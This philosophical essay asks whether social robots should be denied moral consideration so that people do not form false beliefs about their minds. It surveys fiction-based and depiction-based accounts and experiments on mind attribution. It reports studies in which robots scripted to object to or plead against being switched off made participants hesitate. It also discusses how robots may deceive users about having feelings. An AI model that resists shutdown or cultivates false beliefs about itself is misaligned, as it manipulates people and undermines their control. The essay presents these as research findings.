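# Should robots be denied moral consideration to prevent false beliefs about their minds?

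## What is the "pernicious falsity" objection to treating robots as morally considerable?

The "pernicious falsity" objection holds that treating robots as if they mattered morally encourages harmful false beliefs about their minds. It can be illustrated with social robots, which are built to draw social responses from people by their face, voice or movement. One example is Paro, a robotic baby seal that responds when people interact with it. Suppose a woman has a social robot at home. She thanks it when she puts it away for the night, and when a visitor kicks it she tells him to stop. Ethicists disagree about whether she is behaving sensibly. Those who raise the objection worry that conduct like hers will lead people, perhaps the woman herself or a grandchild who is watching, to think that the robot has feelings, which it does not.

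### Social robots and moral considerability

Researchers usually define a robot as a machine with a body, sensors that take in information about its surroundings, and moving parts that let it respond to perform some task. Nyholm (2023) points out in *Social Robots and Society* that a robot vacuum cleaner meets this definition. Designers intend social robots, by contrast, to interact with people in interpersonal ways. Social robots need not look human, although some do, from stylised figures such as NAO and Pepper to Geminoid HI-5, the robotic double of a living person.

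The design works because people anthropomorphise, which means they attribute human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to things that are not human. A child does this when she says her teddy bear is sad, and adults see social meaning even in geometric shapes moving on a screen. Nyholm describes an ongoing dispute about this tendency. Some ethicists consider it a mistake that can lead to deception. Others, including many engineers who build social robots, consider it useful because it makes interactions between people and machines smoother. The pernicious falsity objection belongs with the first view.

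The objection concerns moral considerability. Something is morally considerable if its treatment must be taken into account morally, for whatever reason. In *How could you even ask that?*, the philosopher Alexis Elder (2020) chooses this term over "rights" and "status". She says "rights" presumes a legal framework or a deontological one (a moral theory based on duties), while "status" tends to raise questions about consciousness. She wants to leave open why something is owed consideration, since there can be many reasons.

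The choice matters because, if the debate were about "status" in the sense that invites questions about consciousness, the question itself would partly suggest that treating a robot considerately implies believing it has a mind. Elder points out that things that are plainly not persons can matter morally, including works of art, objects of sentimental attachment and religious artefacts, even those of somebody else's religion. Nobody supposes that a painting suffers when a vandal slashes it. Similarly, the woman who protests at the kick has not committed herself to any opinion about what goes on inside her robot.

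### Internal and relational accounts

On an internal account, whether something is morally considerable depends on its own mental states, such as consciousness or sentience (the capacity to feel). On this view, the woman should ask whether her robot can be hurt. Internal accounts differ over which property matters, and Elder lists rationality, interests, consciousness and sentience as the common candidates. All of these accounts are hard to apply, because philosophers have no agreed way to tell from the outside whether something has the relevant property.

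Elder points out that pigs and dogs have similar mental abilities, yet people in many Western countries eat pigs and keep dogs as companions. Inner qualities evidently do not determine how people treat animals. But a defender of the internal account can reply that people treat pigs wrongly and ought to change.

A relational account bases moral considerability on how an entity appears to people and relates to them. Elder, who also calls such accounts external, takes the contrast from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. In 2010 Coeckelbergh proposed that moral consideration is something people extend to an entity within particular social relations. His reason was partly sceptical. If nobody can be certain of another thing's inner properties, a theory that makes consideration depend on such certainty can never be applied. On his proposal, a robot's features still matter, but only as people experience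 them. No single answer therefore covers all robots. A companion robot in a living room and a welding arm in a factory may call for different treatment because they occupy different places in human life, even if neither has an inner life.

A relational account does not answer the objection by itself. Elder criticizes such accounts for neglecting whether people's beliefs about the other party are true. In ordinary relationships, people care about how somebody makes them feel, but they also want that person's appearance to match what is going on inside. If the woman believes that her robot misses her when she goes out, her belief is false however well she gets on with it.

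A second distinction, separate from the first, is between direct and indirect reasons to treat a thing well. Direct reasons rest on the thing's own interests, and indirect reasons rest on the effects on people. The visitor would have a direct reason not to kick the robot if the kick hurt it. He has indirect reasons if the kick upsets the woman, makes him more callous or sets an example to a child. Elder's category of "external" accounts is broad enough to include some indirect reasons, such as the idea that robots let people practise behaving well towards one another. Coeckelbergh instead classed indirect arguments with the traditional theories, because they are based on the moral standing of the person who acts, whereas his own proposal is based on the relation between person and robot.

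The indirect defense of courtesy to robots is a claim about how that courtesy affects people, and so is the objection that it spreads false beliefs. Both claims can be true, and the question is then which effects are larger.

### The objection, premise by premise

Elder does not set the objection out as a formal argument. It can take the following form:

1. Treating a robot considerately encourages people to believe that it has a mind.
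2. That belief is false.
3. Encouraging the belief is harmful or wrong.
4. Denying robots moral considerability is the right remedy.

If all four hold, people ought to deny that robots are morally considerable.

Elder's article comes closest to this in its list of the risks of "false positives", which attribute to an entity a mind or moral standing that it lacks. Among the risks she collects from other writers are that manufacturers and hackers could manipulate people who respond to a robot as if it were somebody, that people could value real companions less or replace them, and that operators could blame the machine for their own failures. She says that these concerns tend to justify people in questioning whether robots ought to receive moral consideration. That claim is weaker than premise 4, because someone can question a practice, find it harmless or worthwhile, and continue it.

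The list also leaves premise 1 unsupported. According to the research Elder cites, people, including technically informed users, attribute agency, intentions and moral significance to quite simple robots. A stylised face or movement that looks self-directed triggers these attributions before anyone treats the robot considerately. For the objection to work, considerate treatment must strengthen or sustain the belief.

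Believing that a machine has a mind can also lead people to give it moral consideration. Nyholm recalls the case of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who announced that the company's language model LaMDA was a sentient person and ought to have rights. Some commentators replied that his transcripts showed only how easily such systems can confuse their users, which is the same worry about false belief. But Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA had a mind before he asked for moral consideration on its behalf, so his case is not evidence that giving consideration produces the belief.

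Premise 2 is the least disputed of the four, at least for robots now in use. Elder observes that robot ethicists rarely argue that today's robots are conscious on any plausible account that would matter morally. This expert agreement is not proof, since no accepted test for consciousness exists. The Turing Test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, is controversial even as a test of intelligence. Some writers conclude that robot ethics should weigh the risks of false positives against those of false negatives instead of waiting for a perfect test. If a future robot did have feelings, premise 2 would be false for that robot and the objection would not apply to it.

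The premise also depends on what counts as a mind. Researchers commonly describe robots as machines that sense, plan and act. Someone who says that the vacuum cleaner "wants" to get round the sofa may be speaking loosely about something real, since the machine does detect the obstacle and adjust its path. Saying that it is lonely under the stairs is a different kind of claim, and there is no good reason to accept it. The objection is strongest for beliefs about loneliness, pain and affection.

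The alternatives in Premise 3, "harmful" and "wrong", need different support. The word "pernicious" suggests harm, in which case an objector has to show that the false belief leads to bad results, such as the manipulation and neglect on Elder's list. An objector could instead argue that encouraging a false belief is wrong in itself, as the philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued against robot pets. That objection would hold even if everyone concerned were happier for being mistaken.

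### Where the phrase comes from

Elder uses the phrase "pernicious falsity" once, in quotation marks and without a reference. It comes shortly after a long discussion of Amy Olberding's 2015 article on Xunzi, an early Confucian philosopher who defended ritual and etiquette, so that article is the obvious place to look for its source. The subject also fits, since Olberding is answering critics who complain that etiquette is artificial.

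However, the phrase does not appear in any of the passages that Elder quotes from Olberding, or in the passage where Olberding introduces the complaint, which Berninger (2017) reproduces in *Kant, Xunzi and the Artificiality of Manners*. In that passage, Olberding writes of "insincerity and hypocrisy", which is close in meaning. The origin of the phrase is therefore untraced. It may come from elsewhere in Olberding's article, or the quotation marks may signal that Elder is voicing a critic's complaint in her own words. Either way, "pernicious falsity" is a convenient label for a worry that several writers share in part, not the established name of a position with known defenders.

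### Two meanings of "deny"

Premise 4 is ambiguous. Denying robots moral considerability could mean asserting that their treatment does not matter morally, or it could mean refusing to treat them as if it did. A person can do either without the other. The woman may sincerely say that her robot is only a machine and still thank it every night. Thanking it is as-if treatment, which means acting towards a thing as one would if it had a mind, without believing that it has one. Her visitor may have no settled opinion about robots and still decline to thank this one because he does not want the children to get the wrong idea.

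The bad effects of a belief can support only the refusal. If a patient would be miserable believing that she had a serious disease, her doctor has a reason to choose his words with care, and perhaps to leave a remote possibility unmentioned, but her misery is not evidence about whether she has the disease. Similarly, if belief in robot minds leads lonely people to neglect their friends and helps manufacturers escape blame, those effects are reasons to discourage the belief, and perhaps to avoid conduct that spreads it, but they are not evidence about whether robots have minds.

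An objector can also reach the assertion another way. If only things with minds are morally considerable, and robots have no minds, then robots are not morally considerable. This argument is valid, but it relies on an internal account and premise 2, not on premises 1 and 3, so it would still hold even if false beliefs about robots benefited everyone. It also faces the internal account's difficulty in explaining why a painting or another religion's relics should receive any moral consideration.

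The two meanings are closer for someone who thinks that all reasons for treating robots well are indirect. On that view, calling a robot considerable just means that people have reason, for the sake of people, to treat it in certain ways. Harm from false beliefs then counts against its being considerable, but has to be weighed against any benefits of courteous treatment, along with other effects. The result is still a conclusion about how to behave.

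If the objection is meant as advice about behaviour, its proponents need to specify which behaviour they oppose. Declining to thank a robot is very different from kicking it, which the visitor shouldn't do anyway because the robot belongs to somebody else. Public honours are at the other extreme. Saudi Arabia, for example, made Sophia, a humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics, an honorary citizen. Nyholm reports that critics have called Sophia deceptive because its presentation suggests a far more advanced artificial intelligence than it has. Their complaint is about how a company presents its product, so someone could fully accept it and still see nothing wrong with thanking a robotic seal.

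Elder grants that present robots lack the inner states that matter for personhood. But she holds that treating them considerately can be an openly artificial practice, like a funeral or good manners, that trains how people respond to one another. On her view, a person can respect a robot's social role without falsely believing that the robot is a person.

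## Does treating a robot considerately make people believe it has a mind?

Premise 1 of the objection is that considerate treatment creates, strengthens or sustains the belief that a robot has a mind. There is a little evidence for this. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, found that people who imagined repairing a broken robot credited it with more capacity for pleasure than people who imagined only moving it to another room. But nobody in that experiment met a robot, and most of the other research addresses different questions. It is also often unclear whether people who respond warmly to a robot believe anything false about it.

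### Belief, feeling and pretence

Suppose the visitor kicks the woman's robot, and she flinches and says, "Don't, you'll hurt him." She may mean it literally. If so, she has the belief that premise 1 is about, and it should affect other things she does. For example, she would presumably worry about leaving the robot shut in a cupboard all winter.

But she may flinch without believing anything of the kind, as people do when a character in a film puts a hand too near a saw. The feeling is involuntary, and reminding herself of the facts may not stop it. Or she may be pretending, like an adult at a child's tea party who says the tea in an empty cup is hot. She does this on purpose and can stop when she likes. She may also see the robot as depicting a character, as a puppet can depict a frog. Then "him" refers to the character, and she still knows that the object in her hallway is made of plastic.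 These states can occur together, and one may turn into another, but only the literal belief is a mistake about the robot.

People can feel strongly protective of a robot even when they seem not to believe it has a mind. Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots, ran a workshop with Hannes Gassert at a conference in Geneva, where groups played with Pleos, robotic dinosaurs about the size of a small cat. The organisers then told the groups to tie up, strike and "kill" them. Many participants refused, some physically shielded the robots, and the organisers could persuade them to sacrifice only one. *A fictional dualism model of social robots* (Sweeney, 2021) quotes Darling as saying that everyone in the room was fully aware that the robot was only simulating pain. One woman had nevertheless taken out her Pleo's battery, and she later admitted, sheepishly, that she had wanted to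 "spare it the pain". Her embarrassment suggests that she did not really believe the robot could suffer. However, the workshop was not an experiment, and the claim that everyone knew the pain was simulated rests on Darling's own judgement.

Feelings like these can change what people do. Sweeney also recounts the case of an insect-like US military robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them, losing a leg each time. The colonel in charge stopped the test, calling it inhumane, because he could not stand watching the burned machine drag itself along on its last leg. Sweeney comments that he may have felt just what he would have felt for a mine-sniffing dog, without putting robots and dogs in the same category. If she is right, he could have known perfectly well what the machine was and still had the feeling that led him to stop the test.

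### Affection for robots as a response to fiction

Critics of robot pets often describe the affection that elderly people show them as sentimental, meaning, roughly, that the emotion depends on a false and comforting picture of its object. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno questions this description. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, starts from a puzzle that philosophers call the paradox of fiction. It consists of three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true:

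1. People feel genuine emotions towards fictional characters.
2. They do not believe that these characters exist.
3. Nobody can feel a genuine emotion towards something without believing that it exists.

Readers do seem to grieve for Anna Karenina even though they know she never lived, so many philosophers reject or weaken the claim that people can feel real emotion only for what they believe exists. Rodogno argues that if there is a coherent explanation of how readers can feel real grief without making a mistake, it may also cover a man who is fond of a robotic seal. His fondness would then be genuine without being sentimental. Rodogno grants that some owners may still be sentimental, and he concludes that sentimentality can be a vice but is not always wrong.

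This shows that affection for a robot does not imply a false belief, though any particular owner may still hold one. Readers of novels explicitly regard the characters as imaginary, which is why their grief is puzzling. The man with the seal may never have considered whether it has a mind, and the seal has nothing like the word "novel" on a cover to indicate that its mind is imaginary.

Paula Sweeney models a social robot as a mechanical object with a fictional overlay, a view she calls "fictional dualism". The overlay is a character, with wants and a mental life, that people imagine as they interact with the robot. On this view, someone who feels sorry for a robot vacuum cleaner trapped under the sofa pities a character whose plans have gone wrong.

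Sweeney places interacting with a robot between reading a novel, where the author has invented most of the story, and playing with a teddy bear, where the child invents everything. It is closer to playing with the teddy bear, though the robot's designers supply movements, looks and sounds, and the user builds a character on top of them.

Sweeney does not support moral consideration for robots. She argues that audiences weep at films without demanding laws to protect the characters, and that people can likewise feel for robots without owing them anything. She later expanded her model into a book, *Social Robots* (2023). But the model is also a problem for premise 1, because under it a person can talk to a robot, comfort it and become attached to it while knowing that it feels nothing.

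The main difficulty for the model is that people may forget they are engaging with a fiction. Sweeney concedes in her article that people can easily stop seeing the robot as an object whose behaviour encourages a fiction, and that once object and character have become intertwined in their imagination, it takes effort to separate them. An objector could use this concession to explain how premise 1 might come true. The woman starts by playing along, thanks the robot every night for three years, and eventually forgets that she was playing.

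In a footnote, Sweeney also mentions that the sociologist Sherry Turkle distinguishes robots from stuffed toys because robots present themselves to children as able to feel. A child who imagines that a teddy is sad can know that the sadness is imagined. But if a robot whimpers when someone drops it, the child hasn't imagined the whimper and may reasonably take it as evidence that the robot is sad.

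In *ソーシャルロボット倫理へのフィクション論的アプローチ*, a Japanese article on fiction and robot ethics, Kusano (草野) doubts that make-believe accurately describes what people do with robots. Kusano is objecting to an earlier proposal by Mizukami, which relied on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory that engaging with fiction is a game of make-believe. Kusano keeps the comparison with fiction, and suggests that there may be an aesthetic norm that people *ought* to regard social robots as fictions. This version of the idea may be easier to defend, but it is less useful against premise 1, which concerns what people actually come to believe.

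### Robots as depictions

In *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2022), the psychologist Herbert Clark and the human-robot interaction researcher Kerstin Fischer explain why people talk to robots as if they were people or pets while knowing that they are machines, which seems irrational. Clark and Fischer argue that people see a social robot as a depiction of an agent, as they do a ventriloquist's dummy.

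People can view any depiction in three ways. A tourist looking at Michelangelo's David can truthfully say "That is marble", "That is a statue" or "That is David preparing to fight Goliath", and can make the last remark without believing that David himself is there. Similarly, somebody playing football with Asimo, Honda's humanoid robot, can refer to a machine made in Japan, a likeness of a person, or a character who likes kicking balls. In Clark and Fischer's terms, people *engage* with the character by imagining it and responding to it, and at the same time *appreciate* that they are looking at a depiction. The audience at *Hamlet* is horrified when Polonius dies but knows that the actor is unharmed.

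Some of Clark and Fischer's evidence comes from watching people switch between these views. In one recorded conversation, a serving robot called Smooth said "Cheers!" to three Danish adults. One of them, whom the researchers call Beth, looked the robot in the face, raised her glass and said "Cheers" back. A moment later she turned to a companion and spoke in Danish, a language the robot had not used, which would have been very rude in front of a person. This is hard to explain if Beth was courteous because she believed the robot had a mind.

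Clark and Fischer also cite an analysis of an online forum for owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Owners wrote that Aibo got angry or sad, and one considered him part of the family, but 75 percent of the posts also contained words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer".

People also vary in whether they are polite to robots at all. When Smooth greeted people in the lobby of a Danish concert hall, 78 percent returned the greeting, but only 40 percent replied to a robotic wheelchair in a laboratory. About half the people who typed messages to a robot receptionist at a university began with a greeting, and those who did were more likely to make small talk and avoid rude language. Clark and Fischer infer that people differ in their willingness to play along. That fits their account, but the figures would look much the same if the polite half believed the receptionist had feelings and the other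 half did not. Beth's change of manner is better evidence because it happened in one person within seconds.

In *People treat social robots as real social agents* (2023), the psychologists Alexander Eng, Kai Chi Yam and Kurt Gray reject the account, arguing that it fits detached reflection on robots better than actual encounters with them. They compare a robot to an actor playing a werewolf in a haunted house. Visitors know it is an actor, but this knowledge matters very little when the werewolf chases them down a dark corridor.

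Eng and colleagues also point to an experiment by Bartneck and Hue in which people had to switch off a robotic cat after being told that this would erase its memory and personality. When the cat pleaded with them, some people bargained and apologised. One said, "No! I really have to do it now, I'm sorry!" Eng and colleagues argue that people would have no trouble switching the cat off if they saw it only as a depiction.

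This is a serious criticism of the idea that people calmly keep the machine and the character apart while dealing with a robot. Clark and Fischer support that idea partly with a plausible but invented case, in which a bystander sees a forklift hit Asimo and does not rush to its aid as she would for a man. They also expect people to have real emotions while engaged with a character, so the depiction account is compatible with almost any outburst, which makes it difficult to test.

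However, the haunted house is poor support for premise 1. Eng and colleagues say that visitors would laugh if asked, before or after the tour, whether the werewolves were real. So the visitors scream and run but leave with the same beliefs they came in with. If people respond to robots the same way, they may treat a robot as somebody while they are with it and hold no false belief about it afterwards.

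Seeing a robot as an agent is also different from believing it has feelings. Another commentary, *Autonomous social robots are real in the mind's eye of many* (2023), argues that people can represent robots as autonomous social agents, and some people surely do. But psychologists who study how people perceive minds distinguish *agency*, the capacity to plan and act, from *experience*, the capacity to feel. The objection mainly concerns beliefs about experience. According to Eng and colleagues, people credit social robots with moderate agency and low to moderate experience.

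### What people say when researchers ask them

In 2012 Peter Kahn and colleagues reported a study of 90 children and teenagers, aged 9 to 15, who spent about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie and saw a researcher put it in a closet. The participants then answered 40 questions. Clark and Fischer report that 60 percent said Robovie had feelings and 89 percent said a person could sell it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 49 percent said yes to both.

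Clark and Fischer think children may answer questions about feelings and selling differently because the name "Robovie" can refer to either a character or a machine. A child asked about feelings may answer for the character, who chatted and offered a hug, and the same child asked about selling may answer for the machine. They find support in the children's answers when the researchers asked whether Robovie was a living being. Of the children, 14 percent said yes, 48 percent said no, and 38 percent would not commit either way.

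But the two answers are consistent, even if the children meant the same thing by "Robovie" both times. People sell puppies, and hardly anyone thinks puppies have no feelings. Many of the children may have believed that Robovie could be sold but, like a puppy, had feelings, and that it had feelings is the false belief that worries the objector. The percentages are compatible with both readings. Rueben (2023), an engineer commenting on Clark and Fischer, cautions more generally that people may find it hard to observe how they are construing a robot, so their reports about it may be incomplete or wrong.

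Even if 60 percent of the children literally believed that Robovie had feelings, that would not be evidence for or against premise 1, because all the children met the same talkative robot and went through the same session. To learn whether considerate treatment contributed to the belief, the researchers would have needed a second group who met the same robot and treated it differently.

### Which way the causation runs

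If a survey found that people who thank their robots are more likely to think robots have feelings, there would be at least three possible explanations. The belief may lead people to be kind, or kindness may lead to the belief, as premise 1 requires. Or a robot's large eyes and plaintive voice may lead its owner both to thank it and to believe it has feelings, in which case she would be just as likely to believe this if she never thanked it.

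Believing that a robot has a mind probably affects how people treat it. According to *Robots As Intentional Agents* (2017), a review of research on human-robot interaction, perceiving a mind in another party generally leads people to feel more connected to it and behave better. Eng and colleagues describe a study in a hotel staffed by robots, where increasing the robots' perceived capacity for feeling made people like them more and forgive service failures more readily. These effects would produce a correlation between belief and kindness even if premise 1 were false.

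An earlier experiment that often comes up in this debate tested how a robot's behaviour affects people's willingness to switch it off. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people interact with a robot and then gave them the choice of switching it off. The robot behaved in a humanlike way with some people and like a machine with others, and in each group it either objected to being switched off or stayed silent. People were more inclined to leave it on when it objected. They hesitated longest when a robot that had behaved like a machine objected, which the researchers had not expected.

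In the other experiment, Darling and colleagues had participants strike a small, bug-shaped robot with a hammer. According to Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, participants hesitated more if they had first read a story about the robot's personal preferences and experiences.

In both studies, the researchers varied what the robot did, or what people heard about it, and then recorded how people treated it. An experiment on premise 1 would have to vary how people treat a robot and then measure whether they believe it has a mind. The results suggest that a few words from a robot, or about one, can change how people treat it. In a home, the same words might well affect beliefs too, so a researcher who only observed the household could easily mistake the owner's courtesy for the cause of those beliefs.

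The robot's appearance also matters. *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, a study of how people perceive an edible gelatin artefact, cites an experiment in which participants rated humanlike robots higher in capacity for experience than mechanical-looking ones.

### Experiments that varied the treatment

Tanibe and colleagues tested whether helping a robot changes beliefs about its mind by varying the help first and measuring the beliefs afterwards. They analysed answers from 129 people (median age 20, recruited through acquaintances), who each read one of four versions of a short story in Japanese. In every version, a relative's humanlike housework robot, HK-12, breaks down and starts moving its arms aimlessly. Either the reader ("you") or the relative then repairs it or moves it to the next room. Participants then rated how capable HK-12 was of pleasure, pain, planning and fifteen other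 things.

Readers who imagined repairing the robot themselves rated its capacity for pleasure higher than readers who imagined moving it. Among readers who imagined acting themselves, helping accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained. The effect did not appear among readers who imagined the relative doing the repair. Those who imagined helping also agreed more strongly that HK-12 had a moral claim to good treatment and were more reluctant to throw it away.

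Tanibe and colleagues explain the result by a theory of moral perception, which holds that people think of a moral act as involving one party who acts and another who feels the effects. Someone who believes she has done a good deed therefore tends to see its recipient as able to enjoy it. If the theory is correct, it gives premise 1 a mechanism that does not depend on the robot's design. It would also suggest that courtesy affects the person who practises it more than the people who watch, so the woman who thanks her robot would be at more risk of believing it has a mind than the grandchild watching her. But Tanibe and colleagues suggest that the effect may instead be missing in observers because readers found it hard to imagine the observer's situation vividly.

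The experiment has several weaknesses as a test of premise 1. The clearest effect was on a single rating, for pleasure. When the researchers combined all the ratings that concern experience, the effect among those who imagined helping was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = .087). The helping story also told readers that "you worried about HK-12", while the story in which the reader moved the robot didn't mention worry. People usually worry like this about things that can suffer, so the wording may have suggested a mind before the repair began.

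The repaired robot also presumably works again, while the one in the next room is still broken. This difference probably does not explain the result, because it was also present when the relative did the repair, and the effect disappeared in that case.

More evidence exists about cruelty. Ward and colleagues found that people credit a robot with more capacity for pain after reading that someone deliberately harmed it. Wieringa and colleagues tested this again in two experiments with 429 and 677 participants, after registering their hypotheses and methods. Participants read about a robot called George and a Dr. Richardson, who either stabbed its sensors with a scalpel or regularly re-oiled its circuits. The researchers described George either as able to detect and show emotions or as having no emotional abilities. The table gives participants' average agreement that George could feel pain,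 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| George as described | Experiment | Harmed | Cared for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects and shows emotions | 1 | 2.95 | 2.61 |
| Detects and shows emotions | 2 | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| No emotional abilities | 1 | 2.09 | 1.84 |
| No emotional abilities | 2 | 1.57 | 1.34 |

Harm raised the ratings in every row, but only slightly. It accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in the first experiment and 2 percent in the second, while the description of George accounted for 8 and 14 percent on the same measure. In these stories, what people read about the robot's abilities affected the ratings far more than how Dr. Richardson treated it. This fits the view that design and presentation are the main sources of belief in robot minds, although a written description is only a stand-in for design.

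All the averages are also well below 4, the midpoint of the scale. On the whole, participants denied that George could feel pain, and those who read about the scalpel denied it a little less firmly. People who cite such results as evidence of false belief are pointing to a slightly weaker disbelief. A small shift might still matter if it accumulated over years of daily contact, but an experiment with a single story cannot show whether that happens.

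Harm did not raise participants' ratings of George's mind as a whole, either. Those who attributed more pain to it also attributed more of other mental capacities, which should have raised the overall ratings. But among participants who gave the same answer about pain, those who had read about the harm rated George's mind lower, and the two effects cancelled out. Wieringa and colleagues suggest that participants may have played down the robot's mind to justify the harm, or had an automatic reaction and then corrected it on reflection, but their data are not enough to tell whether either explanation is right.

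These findings complicate premise 1. If helping and harming a robot both encourage people to imagine that it has a mind, indifference would be the treatment least likely to encourage that belief. The two sets of experiments cannot establish this ranking, because neither compared all three treatments and they found differences in different feelings. Tanibe and colleagues compared help with neutral treatment and found a difference in the pleasure people attributed to the robot, while Wieringa and colleagues compared harm with care and found a difference in attributed pain.

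Clark and Fischer describe an experiment that comes closer to an encounter with a real robot. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed adults a video of a handler either feeding and stroking a Pleo, a robot dinosaur, or punching and choking it. Those who saw the violent video were more aroused and reported more pity for the robot. The experiment varied how the robot was treated, but the result concerns viewers' feelings, and people can pity a robot without believing it has a mind, just as they can pity a character they know to be fictional.

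Premise 1 therefore still needs a direct test with real robots and repeated courtesy. Researchers could give the same robot to a few hundred households, ask a randomly chosen half to greet and thank it every day, and return after six months to ask everyone what they think the robot can feel. The questions would have to distinguish the machine from the character it plays. Researchers could also observe what people do when the robot breaks down and replacing it costs less than repairing it.

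## What would be wrong with false beliefs about a robot's mind?

Suppose researchers ran that six-month trial, and more people in the households that thanked their robots came to believe that the robots had feelings. The objector would still need premise 3, which says that encouraging this belief is harmful or wrong. Many false beliefs are harmless, such as a mistaken belief about the year a film came out, and people don't campaign against the habits that spread them. Robert Sparrow, however, objects to robot pets even when their owners are happy with them.

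### Sparrow's argument against robot pets

Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, was responding to the idea that robot pets could keep lonely old people company. The most advanced robot pet at the time was probably Sony's Aibo, which could display six "emotions". Promotional material described it as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Sparrow's argument can be set out in five steps:

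1. Robot pets do not feel or experience anything.
2. The most important benefits of having a pet come from a relationship with a creature that has experiences of its own.
3. An owner can therefore seem to get these benefits from a robot only by mistaking it, consciously or unconsciously, for a real animal.
4. People have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and this mistake breaches it.
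5. It is therefore unethical to design and make robots that rely on the mistake or encourage it.

Step 2 depends on what companionship is. A woman can share a walk with her dog only if the dog experiences the walk too. Sparrow adds that feelings get their value from the relationships they belong to. If a man falls in love with a horse, people do not think his life is going better, however happy he is. Sparrow thinks the pleasure an owner takes in a robot's "company" likewise adds nothing to her life.

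Step 3 is the weakest. Sparrow accepts that owners know they have bought a robot. But if an owner sincerely says she loves it as she would love a real dog, and not as she might love a car, he infers that she subconsciously holds a mistaken belief. Rodogno's comparison with fiction offers another explanation, that her feeling is genuine and she believes nothing false. Sparrow's inference also makes it very hard for her to show that she is not deluded, because he would treat reports of greater affection as stronger evidence of delusion.

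Sparrow blames designers more than owners. He says it may be over-dramatic to call an owner unethical when she is only being foolish. He thinks designers act wrongly if they intend people to become attached through false beliefs, and may act wrongly even if they only foresee it. He doesn't object to robots as toys, and says giving one to an elderly relative is like giving them a television or a spinning top. But he thinks it wrongs the relative to give them a robot dog while hoping or foreseeing that they will treat it as a real pet.

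The argument therefore supports premise 3 mainly in cases where people encourage others to make the mistake. It gives Sparrow little reason to object to the woman who thanks her robot at night, unless she can foresee that her grandchild will conclude that the robot has feelings.

### Can a weak duty outweigh a real comfort?

Sparrow does not specify how weak the duty is. He allows that some self-deception serves people's interests and may even be virtuous, and he notes that people who overestimate their abilities perform better at various tasks. In his view, the duty applies when a delusion leads someone to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship.

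In the abstract on PhilArchive for his 2012 reply, *Robots and reality*, the philosopher Russell Blackford says people commonly think something is seriously wrong with a life lived in ignorance of important but unpleasant truths. But he also says that some misunderstanding of reality may be necessary for health and success, and that it is unclear how insistent people should be about seeking the truth.

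How bad a false belief is depends partly on how important its subject is. A wife who doesn't know that her husband has despised her for thirty years is ignorant of something that affects most of her life. A widower who half believes that his robotic seal likes having him near is wrong about something much smaller, and the belief might even help him sleep. There is evidence for benefits of this general kind. Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who are critical of much of the field, accept in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2020) that there is evidence that the robotic seal Paro can improve the health and well-being of vulnerable users.

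If other considerations can override a weak duty, the widower's better sleep should override this one. Sparrow could reply that the comfort is not a real benefit because the relationship is worthless. But then his verdict depends on that claim, and the duty to see the world accurately adds little. He also concedes in a footnote that ill-founded relationships may bring benefits other than those of a normal relationship, and better sleep seems to be one of them.

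Suppose the widower starts refusing his sister's visits because he would rather sit with the seal. He is losing something valuable, perhaps partly because of his false belief. But someone who didn't believe in a duty to see the world accurately would object just as strongly. The duty seems decisive only when the comfort is slight and nothing else is at stake.

Sparrow tries to show that truth matters more than this by adapting the experience machine thought experiment. A family connects its grandparents to a virtual reality system that makes them believe they are going to balls and skiing downhill. In fact they are lying in a drab room in a nursing home and hardly see anyone. Sparrow says few people would find this acceptable, even if the grandparents learned the truth and chose to stay connected. He concludes that illusory experiences count for nothing in a human life.

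But his example combines illusion with neglect. If the grandparents had visitors all day and used the machine for an hour each evening, much of the objection would disappear. Some of it would probably remain if they believed they had really been skiing, and that remainder is a better measure of how much accurate belief matters in itself. Accurate belief does seem to matter, but probably not enough to outweigh the widower's sleep.

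### False friends and counterfeit money

Aristotle compares a false friend to a counterfeiter in a passage of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1165b) that Elder quotes. He imagines a man who loves another for being useful or pleasant but pretends to love him for his character. If the other man talked himself into believing this, he must blame himself. If the pretence deceived him, he can justly complain, with more reason than someone who has received counterfeit money, because friendship is more valuable than money.

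Elder had already applied the comparison with money to robots. The ethicist John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, cites her papers *False Friends and False Coinage* (2015) and *Robot Friends for Autistic Children* (2017) among works that warn of counterfeit relationships with robots. The second paper is subtitled "Monopoly money or counterfeit currency?" Monopoly money imitates real money but cheats nobody, because all the players know what it is, whereas a forger makes a banknote so that people will take it for a real one.

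A robot's displays of affection could lead to either kind of false belief, one caused by someone else's deception or one caused by self-deception. The robot is not a false friend in Aristotle's sense, because it has no motives to hide. The company that sells it is closest to his counterfeiter. A customer who believed the claim that Aibo had real emotions can complain about the advertising. On Aristotle's view, a customer who read an honest description and still persuaded herself that the emotions were real has only herself to blame. That seems too harsh if she is a child or very lonely.

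The comparison also helps explain how a mistake about friendship can be harmful. People who accept a forged banknote hand over real goods for it. Similarly, someone who mistakes a robot for a friend may give it time, trust and loyalty that she would give only to a friend, and get none in return.

### Deceiving without meaning to

Aristotle's false friend knows that he is pretending, but many robot designers don't want to fool anyone. Ethicists disagree about whether designers can deceive people without meaning to. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper define deception as the intentional creation of false beliefs. They conclude that using the robot seal Paro involves no deception, since it can comfort people without anyone intending them to think it is real.

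Sharkey and Sharkey reject this definition and focus on the person who ends up with the false belief. They point out that deception in nature requires no intention. Birds avoid the palatable viceroy butterfly because it has the markings of the monarch, which they recognise as inedible. Baby dolls designed as toys deceive some people with dementia, who take them for real babies. On this view, if a woman believes that her robot cares about her, the robot's appearance and behaviour have deceived her, even if its designers only wanted to entertain her.

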